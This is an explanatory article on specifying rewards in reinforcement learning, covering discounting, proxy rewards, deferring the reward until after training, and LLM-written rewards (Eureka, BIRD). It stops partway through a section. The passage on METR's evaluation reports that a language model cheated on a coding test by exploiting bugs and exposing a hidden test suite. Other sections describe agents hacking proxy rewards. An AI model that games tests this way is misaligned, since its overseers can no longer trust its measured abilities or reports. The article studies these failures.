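# Specifying rewards and objectives in reinforcement learning, and leaving the choice until after training

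## What has to be specified before a reinforcement learning agent is trained

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer's code computes at every step. Researchers have used the method to play board games, steer stratospheric balloons and control robots. Its standard form has no separate channel for instructions, so before training starts, the designer has to express everything they want through the reward and the rule for adding rewards up. People often get both wrong, and fixing a mistake usually means retraining the agent. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried training the agent first and choosing the goal, the reward or even the rule for adding rewards up afterwards.

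### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that affects what happens next. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that it takes action a in state s. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action.

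For example, a robot might stand in a corridor of cells with a prize on each side. The prize two cells to its left is worth 5, and the prize ten cells to its right is worth 10. The states are the cells, the actions are "left" and "right", and the run ends when the robot reaches a prize. The reward function R is 5 at the left prize, 10 at the right prize and 0 everywhere else.

Any run produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, where the small number counts the steps taken so far. The designer needs a rule that turns such streams into one quantity to maximise, and that rule is the optimisation criterion. By far the most common one is the expected discounted sum:

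J(π) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. One can interpret γ as the probability that the agent survives each step. The agent then lives for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

Many algorithms work with a related quantity, the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the policy is "always go left". Going left at once has a Q-value of 5 × 0.9² = 4.05. Going right first delays the reward by two steps, so its Q-value is 5 × 0.9⁴ = 3.28. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can act well by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

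Most attempts to postpone the choice of reward depend on a second way to write J(π). Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, count how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted by γ as before. J(π) is then the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count. For the robot that walks left, the counts are 1 for the starting cell, 0.9 for the next and 0.81 for the cell with the prize, so J(π) is again 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. For a fixed policy, the counts do not depend on the reward, so an agent can learn them before anyone has chosen one.

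### The choices a designer makes

A designer writes the terms of the reward and weights them against each other. The designer also sets the discount factor, the horizon (how many steps count), the conditions that end a run, the length of a time step, and how the agent should treat risk.

Changing the discount factor can change the best policy even if the reward function stays the same. At γ = 0.9, the far prize in the corridor is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49 and the near one 4.05, so the robot should go left. At γ = 0.99, the far prize is worth 9.04 and the near one 4.90, so it should go right. The best direction switches at about γ = 0.917. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an agent chooses between a "printer loop" and a "mail loop". The mail loop brings in more reward, but a discounting agent picks the printer loop whenever γ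 is below about 0.8027.

The discount factor γ should ideally come from the task, according to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), because its value is part of the objective. In practice, engineers who train neural networks often also treat it as a tuning parameter, lowering it to make training more stable even when the task involves no discounting. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares training at different discount factors when the true measure of performance is an undiscounted total over a limited time. It finds that the best value depends on the task and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In one task, a high discount factor does worse because the resulting policy takes a longer route to reach a large object before it turns to a small one.

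Some researchers doubt that discounted reward is the right criterion. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor suits general use, for example as a model of human preferences. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that for tasks with no natural end, the discounted formulation no longer picks out an optimal policy when a neural network or another approximation replaces an exact table of values. They recommend maximising the average reward per step instead. Their objection does not apply to a corridor where the run stops at the first prize.

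The remaining choices matter just as much. Each row of the table below keeps the corridor and its two prizes the same and changes one other thing. There is no discounting unless γ appears in the row.

| What the designer fixes | One setting | Near / far prize | Another setting | Near / far prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a second reward term | each step costs 0.5 | 4 / 5 | each step costs 0.7 | 3.6 / 3 |
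| Horizon | 20 steps | 5 / 10 | 8 steps | 5 / 0 |
| Termination (γ = 0.99) | run ends at the first prize | 4.90 / 9.04 | robot returns to the start and goes on for ever | 246 / 95 |
| Time step (γ = 0.95 per step) | one second per cell, one step per second | 4.51 / 5.99 | same speed, two steps per second | 4.07 / 3.58 |
| Attitude to risk (far prize present 60% of the time) | maximise the expected value | 5 / 6 | maximise the worst case | 5 / 0 |

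The change in each row alters which policy is best. The time step is probably the easiest to overlook, because it looks like an engineering detail. If a designer doubles the rate at which the robot acts but leaves γ unchanged, the robot discounts future rewards more heavily per second. *About Time* (2025) avoids this by raising γ to the power of the time elapsed instead of the number of decisions taken. Risk is also easy to overlook, because the standard criterion takes an expected value, so a designer who never considers risk has still chosen to be indifferent to it.

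The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the reward "part of the model, not a fact of nature". Researchers can easily forget this because most of them report results on established benchmarks that come with a reward function, as Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. People who build a system for a real application have to specify the reward themselves, and Roy counts this among the hardest parts of their work.

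### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The reward that a designer writes down is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what the designer wanted, which may not be written down anywhere. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy reward but fails to achieve what the designer wanted.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a classic case, in which researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020)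 describes the points as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a "potential-based" form, in which, roughly, the agent loses by moving back what it gained by moving forward.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, since it never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1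 for each room is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues then prove that when policies may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is safe in this sense only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. They acknowledge that this standard is strict, because a single reversed pair counts against a proxy even if training would never produce either policy.

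*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to how reward hacking happens in practice. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing base policy meets. Optimising the proxy can then break the correlation. Hacking has occurred when the policy π trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the policy π_ref it started from, or J(π, R_true) < J(π_ref, R_true) in the notation of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). CoastRunners seems to fit this definition, because a player trying to win the race will hit targets on the way, and the correlation between points and progress fails only for an agent that optimises nothing except points.

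In a case from June 2026, the proxy was a test score. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. For example, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a hidden test suite.

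The result depends on how the runs that broke the rules are scored. If they count as failures, which is METR's normal practice, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the test is reliable. The scoring rule therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Because METR tested a finished model, the results do not show which rewards in training, if any, encouraged the cheating. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often it happens.

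The terminology is loose. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on AI alignment, lists "specification gaming", "Goodhart's law" and "outer misalignment" as near-synonyms of "reward hacking", and adds that the meaning of "reward hacking" has drifted recently.

### Leaving part of the objective open

Deferral means leaving part of the objective unspecified during training and choosing it afterwards, without retraining from scratch. Proposals differ widely in how much they leave unspecified.

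The most modest methods leave only the choice of goal until after training. The agent practises reaching many different states, and afterwards someone names the one it should go to. The reward is then 1 at that state and 0 elsewhere. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, note that such an agent cannot handle a dense reward, which is positive or negative in many states along the way.

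The designer can leave more open by listing the features that make up the reward in advance and choosing only their weights after training. The reward is then w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature that measures something about a step, such as a prize collected or energy used, and each w is its weight. In the corridor, the designer could wait until after training to choose between a penalty of 0.5 per step and one of 0.7, but could add a penalty for noise only if noise were already one of the features.

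Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to handle any reward function. The agent trains without a task, and when it is given a reward it has to produce a good policy by elementary computation, with no further learning or planning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines the tasks as a family that shares its states, actions, transition probabilities, starting conditions and discount factor, and differs only in the reward. Much of the designer's list is therefore still fixed before training. Someone who wants the far prize from a corridor robot pretrained at γ = 0.9 cannot raise γ afterwards. They have to overstate the prize, to at least 11.62, before the robot will turn right.

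Even the criterion can be chosen after training. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) let the user supply any differentiable function of the visit counts at that point. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the function is a sum of the visit counts weighted by the rewards. Other functions can express aims that no such sum can, such as spreading visits as evenly as possible. The visit counts still depend on a discount factor, which cannot be changed after training.

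Researchers give two reasons for leaving the choice of reward until after training. One is to avoid training a new agent for each task. Touati and colleagues note that in work on language and images, one model pretrained on unlabelled data adapts to a wide range of tasks, while a reinforcement learning agent normally learns one reward function or a small family of them and has to be retrained for the next. The other reason is that people often do not know the reward when training begins, or state it badly. Di Ventura and colleagues' definition requires the later tasks to be unknown during training. OpenAI wrote after the boat race that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so people fall back on imperfect proxies that are easy to measure.

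I find the first reason the stronger of the two.

An agent whose reward is chosen after training can still be given a bad reward, but the reward can be replaced without another training run. With such an agent, the CoastRunners researchers could have switched from the game score to progress along the course as soon as they saw the boat going in circles. They would still have had to notice the circling and write a better reward.

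## Hand-written rewards: ten papers on self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes like the one in CoastRunners across research on self-driving cars. They collected 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving. These were all the ones they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues when the survey began, plus some from respected venues for self-driving research. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers, such as the discount factor, the length of a time step and how the reward was designed.

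Knox and colleagues then applied eight "sanity checks". Four test for outright flaws: rewards for driving style instead of the drive's outcome, rankings that contradict what people agree on, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a trained agent has found. The other four test for warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

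### Crashing or staying parked

Two of the checks need only arithmetic. One compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a trip in which it never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer that the car stay parked. They estimated the total reward for both trips under nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth paper's task, a collision appears to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher total.

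The table shows their estimates for four of the nine. The totals leave out discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as an aid to training rather than part of the task when every drive ends.

| Main terms of the reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre towards the destination, −0.00002 for total damage to the car | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| speed in km/h at every step, −100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
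| up to 1 per step for driving at the desired speed, −1 for a crash | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| −0.01 per step, −10 for a crash, 1 for arriving | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the first three rows, the agent earns so much by moving that half a trip easily outweighs the crash penalty. The reward in the fourth row and one other pass this check. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice.

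The fourth row comes from a paper about crossing intersections. Suppose a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest crash halfway. The expected total is 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to −1, the total for staying parked, gives p = 0.835, or about five successful trips for every crash. A successful trip covers about 20 metres and one that crashes covers half that, so driving scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes less than once every 0.11 km.

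The other reward function breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km, which makes it the strictest of the nine. For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. Even under this reward function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car.

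The comparison is harsh in some ways. One of the nine papers used a racing video game, where road safety standards do not apply. The two reward functions that passed the first check come from tasks on 20 to 40 metres of intersection or curve, which are presumably more dangerous than an average stretch of road, but that seems unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. To match the drunk teenager, who by this estimate would crash about once every 2,000 km, the intersection task would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

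Designers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and with too large a penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward is part of the task and should not depend on how well the current agent drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

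### Reward shaping

Raising the penalty gradually is a form of reward shaping, as were the points in CoastRunners. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, including eight of the ten they studied closely. Some designers rewarded overtaking, while others penalised changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or steering anything but straight ahead. The behaviour they encouraged is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

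None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or gave any guarantee that the shaping was safe. Only Jaritz and colleagues discussed the harm it did. They reported that their racing car did not take the best path, partly because the reward kept it near the centre of the track.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the potential-based form of shaping, which cannot change the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its "potential". Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

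F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first extra reward in a run is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), although if the run ends, the final state must have a potential of 0. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and does not affect their ranking.

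The corridor robot shows the difference. At γ = 0.99, it should go right to reach the far prize. A designer might add a bonus of 1 for each step to the right to speed up learning. Walking straight to the prize would then be worth 18.6, but stepping right and left forever would be worth 50.3, so the best policy would never reach the prize. Suppose the designer instead uses a potential equal to the number of cells the robot has moved to the right. The first step right then earns 0.99, and stepping back earns −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. Going back and forth therefore earns nothing in total.

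Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure with a bicycle. If the designer adds a reward for balancing, the agent may learn to ride in circles because turning towards the goal would risk a fall.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, though the course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this result needs an assumption about the transition probabilities. The notes also cite a proof that adding Φ to the agent's initial Q-values gives the same benefits as the extra rewards. This kind of shaping therefore amounts to giving the agent a better first guess at the Q-values, whereas the driving papers' bonuses and penalties can change which policies are best.

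### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the ten author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight described a version of the same process. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, since the designers would have noticed them and adjusted the reward. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and conditions the designers used to test it. Knox and colleagues accept the practice when watching the agent teaches the designer something about what the task should measure, or when the designer is tuning shaping that is separate from the true reward.

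Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For one paper, even the first author did not know how much simulated time a step represented. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose that developers document these choices in a "Reward Report". It would record which measures of performance the developers considered and why they chose the system's states, actions and rewards. Developers would revise it after seeing how the system behaved.

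In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards. The participants came from four American research universities and included 17 PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents would earn a $10 bonus.

The test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it cannot eat while it is thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and must then go to the water and drink. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

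A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and comparing that policy's score with the score of the best policy under the exact reward. They found that 53% of participants had submitted a reward invalid in at least some layouts of the grid. Of the rewards, 83% worked with the food and water in adjacent corners, but fewer than half worked with the food and water in opposite corners.

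One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. Each number looks sensible on its own, but the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, earning 0.3 per step. Booth and colleagues think that scoring states by how good they seem relative to each other was the main cause of invalid rewards. 83% of participants talked about how good each state was compared with the others, while only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time.

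A reward can also be overfitted to a learning algorithm, which means that it works well with the algorithm the designer used but worse than some other reward across a wider range of algorithms. Booth and colleagues used four algorithms to train agents with 107 reward functions that participants had tried. One of these rewards led to a score of 232,055 over 5,000 episodes with DDQN, but only 107 with A2C. The difference was still statistically significant when they repeated the comparison with 30 more runs.

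In a larger experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them, and repeated the ranking with other training settings. Changing the discount factor made the rankings almost unrelated, but it also changes the agent's objective. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, is a cleaner test because it is not part of the objective. At two learning rates, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

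Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards. I would put less weight on this figure. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test did not use the participant's own choice of algorithm and settings, so it does not show that the final reward did better with those.

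The finding about invalid rewards is more convincing because it does not depend on a learning algorithm. The standard for "expert" was generous, since some participants could qualify by passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth, but a grid with four possible reward values is also far simpler than a road. Language models can now do some of the writing and tuning, and each attempt takes less computation if the agent accepts new rewards without retraining. As in CoastRunners, though, someone still has to notice a bad result.

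### Checking rewards against people's preferences

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) offer a way to check a reward before training an agent on it. A person ranks a set of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did over a whole run. The reward function and discount factor produce a second ranking of the same trajectories. The "Trajectory Alignment Coefficient", which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs the rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

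In their driving example, a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Every pair counts equally, so a reward function can score fairly high even if it ranks a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked. Potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient as long as the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

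Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw a domain expert's supposed ranking of 12 trajectories, then chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions. They chose the reward that led to better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings.

Muslimani and colleagues, however, generated the ranking from the true score instead of asking a human expert, so it was perfectly consistent and correct. The study shows that the coefficient helps people match a good ranking, but it did not test whether people can provide one. The method also assumes that the person's preferences don't form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Muslimani and colleagues warn that it may mislead if the stated preferences differ from what the person believes.

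Ranking whole trajectories avoids judging one state at a time, but it does not tell the designer which terms to include, and even an obvious term can go wrong. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a taxi for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then earns as much as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The designer also has to weigh time, comfort and injuries against each other. Knox and colleagues suggest converting them all into money, as governments do for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

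*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing the terms and the weights. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic", for example, becomes "minimise time", which the designer can measure as the length of the trip in seconds. An algorithm then finds the set of measurements that takes the fewest resources and still accounts for everything the designer cares about, using a diagram of which measurements cause which others.

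The weights come from a person's answers to questions about hypothetical trips. Someone might choose between a 20-minute trip that costs $10 and a 30-minute trip that costs $5. The answer shows whether ten minutes are worth more or less than $5 to them, and rules out the weights that imply the opposite. The algorithm picks each question to narrow the remaining weights as much as it can, so the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

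Shi and Knox have not yet tested the procedure on people or by training an agent. It assumes that someone can work out the causal relationships and that a weighted sum can capture what the person wants. The person never gets a question whose answer could contradict the earlier ones, so a mistaken answer rules out the correct weights without any sign of a problem.

Choosing good measurements also remains difficult. In one of their own examples, Shi and Knox represent "minimise collisions" by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). A car that brakes hard to avoid a collision would score badly on both.

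## Rewards written by language models: the BIRD benchmark

A language model can take over much of the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed in people. The model writes a reward function as computer code, a program trains an agent on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. This is the main alternative to leaving the choice of reward until after training. The reward is still chosen before training, but each new attempt uses computer time instead of a researcher's time.

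### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the process with a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model receives a description of the task and information about the simulator, and proposes eight reward functions. A program checks that each function runs. All eight pass, so the system trains a separate policy on each for a million steps and measures how often the policy presses the button.

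The best of the eight policies succeeds 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeds. The system keeps the reward that produced the best policy and tells the model how each of that reward's terms, such as "reach" and "press", changed during training. The model then revises the reward for the next round. The same model wrote all eight rewards for the same task, so the method depends heavily on training a policy with each one and discarding the failures.

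The system in this example, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), started the current line of work. It used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Each search ran for five rounds, with 16 rewards per round. On 24 of the 29 tasks, Eureka's rewards did as well as or better than existing ones written by reinforcement learning researchers. Eureka could also start from a human-written reward and improve it. Ma and colleagues suspect that people generally know which measurements matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

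To pick a winner in each round, Eureka needs a way to score the trained policies. The problem it solves is to

find the reward R that maximises F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that training produces under R, and F, the "fitness function", gives that policy a score. In the button example, F is the success rate. A score like this can be a poor reward, because an untrained arm may never press the button and so never learn anything, but it is good enough for comparing finished policies.

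Ma and colleagues took F from the benchmarks and acknowledged that it may not match what people want. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to improve. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and of the one trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by the comments. That policy ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

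The designer has to supply F for a new task. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing F is not necessarily easier than writing the reward itself. The paper instead uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to compare agents trained for the racing game. A person then comments on the winner of each round.

### Comparing the methods

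Many other variants followed Eureka. Some keep a population of rewards instead of only the best one, while others search through a tree of revisions. Their inventors tested them with different language models, tasks and training budgets, which makes the results hard to compare. The Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design, or BIRD, implements 14 methods as settings of a single program.

The BIRD team compared six of them on 21 tasks from four suites. Ten are Meta-World tasks for a robot arm, five are simple Gym MuJoCo control tasks such as hopping, four are Assistax tasks in which a robot arm cares for a patient, and two are HumanoidBench tasks, walking and crawling. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards without seeing the "reference reward", the reward function that comes with each task.

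Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search. The sixth, CARD, trained four and ran on two suites. Four of the five larger searches picked winners by the reference reward, or by the success rate on Meta-World. The fifth, RDA, is designed to work without a fitness function (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*). It breaks the instruction into steps and uses a vision-language model to judge how well the robot in a video completes each one.

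REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat the rest. The original *REvolve* (2024) computes fitness from human feedback, but the BIRD team used the benchmarks' own measures, so the comparison does not test how much human feedback helps.

The team also tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA or CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

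- giving the language model a history of four turns when it writes a reward;
- summarising the feedback it receives;
- using task success as the fitness function;
- evaluating the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the final version.

The other 26, which included tips on writing rewards and a population of 16 surviving rewards, showed no clear benefit.

Even the value of repeated revision is uncertain. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single round of 32. The BIRD team divided 16 rewards into rounds in different ways and found little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three.

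Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write rewards for an agent that has to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds. In its first attempts, the model often wrote rewards that the agent could keep collecting without finishing the task, or misunderstood the information that the simulator provided. In one task, revising the reward after short test runs raised the success rate to 97.6%, compared with 2.3% for an agent that had only the task's own reward. But much of the benefit seems to come from warning the model about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues included the same warnings in the first prompt, none of six comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit from revision after correction for multiple tests.

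The BIRD team next tried to build a better method from simple parts, starting with RDA and testing 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The last one, ERA-U, adds five design choices to RDA. For example, the language model describes its design before writing the code, and a new reward replaces the current best only if it performs better. On those four tasks, ERA-U's average success rate was 21 percentage points higher than RDA's (95% confidence interval 11 to 32).

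A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks rewards by the reference reward instead of the vision-language model's ratings. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and also when the team left out every task used in development. ERA-U doesn't use the benchmark score while it searches, but the team used that score to choose ERA-U's design.

Some newer methods are more complicated. In *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, one language model role explores new rewards, another refines them cautiously, and a third combines the best. The BIRD results are a reason to ask whether such additions still help on other tasks and in other systems.

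### High scores and intended behaviour

Two members of the BIRD team watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated each clip on a five-point scale for completion (whether the robot achieved the task). For every suite except Gym MuJoCo, they also rated naturalness (whether the robot achieved the task in the way they expected). The table shows scores and ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the raters and the benchmark ranked the clips in the same order.

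| Suite | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Correlation of score with completion | Correlation of score with naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | not rated |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | nearly all ratings at the minimum |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

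The overall averages are almost equal only because differences in opposite directions cancel out. The raters' scores were higher than the benchmark's on Assistax, where they could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose but often could not tell from the video whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, their scores were lower than the reference reward's, because that reward gives credit for upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling.

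Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their limbs frantically. To test whether this happened only because reinforcement learning tends to find strange policies, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the reward is at least partly responsible. HumanoidBench's walking reward multiplies scores for standing upright, moving at one metre per second and using little effort, but it has no term for how the legs should move.

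A benchmark's reference reward is therefore also a proxy reward, and an agent can hack it. On Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

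Such cases were uncommon in the whole sample, where only 11 of the 75 clips with high completion scores (15%) also got a low score for naturalness. The study is also small, with only two tasks from HumanoidBench, and both raters helped write the paper and knew its purpose. When both rated the same clips, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, so other people may not share their finer judgements about naturalness. The finding about the nine humanoid policies is more reliable, because few people would call flailing or hopping backwards a normal walk.

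Other researchers have seen similar behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a humanoid trained with a Eureka reward threw a package to its destination instead of pushing it as instructed. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that was told to trot but could earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. The termination rule matters too. In an experiment described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), researchers looked for as many different gaits as possible on a standard humanoid walking task. When they removed the rule that ends a run if the robot falls, they found a humanoid that could move without using its feet.

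### Training well and capturing what the designer wanted

A reward can make training succeed without capturing what the designer wanted. In the search for a better reward, only F has to express the designer's aim, and R can be anything that leads to a policy with a high F. The BIRD team examined this by measuring the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. On their scale, a distance of 0 means the two rewards lead to the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart.

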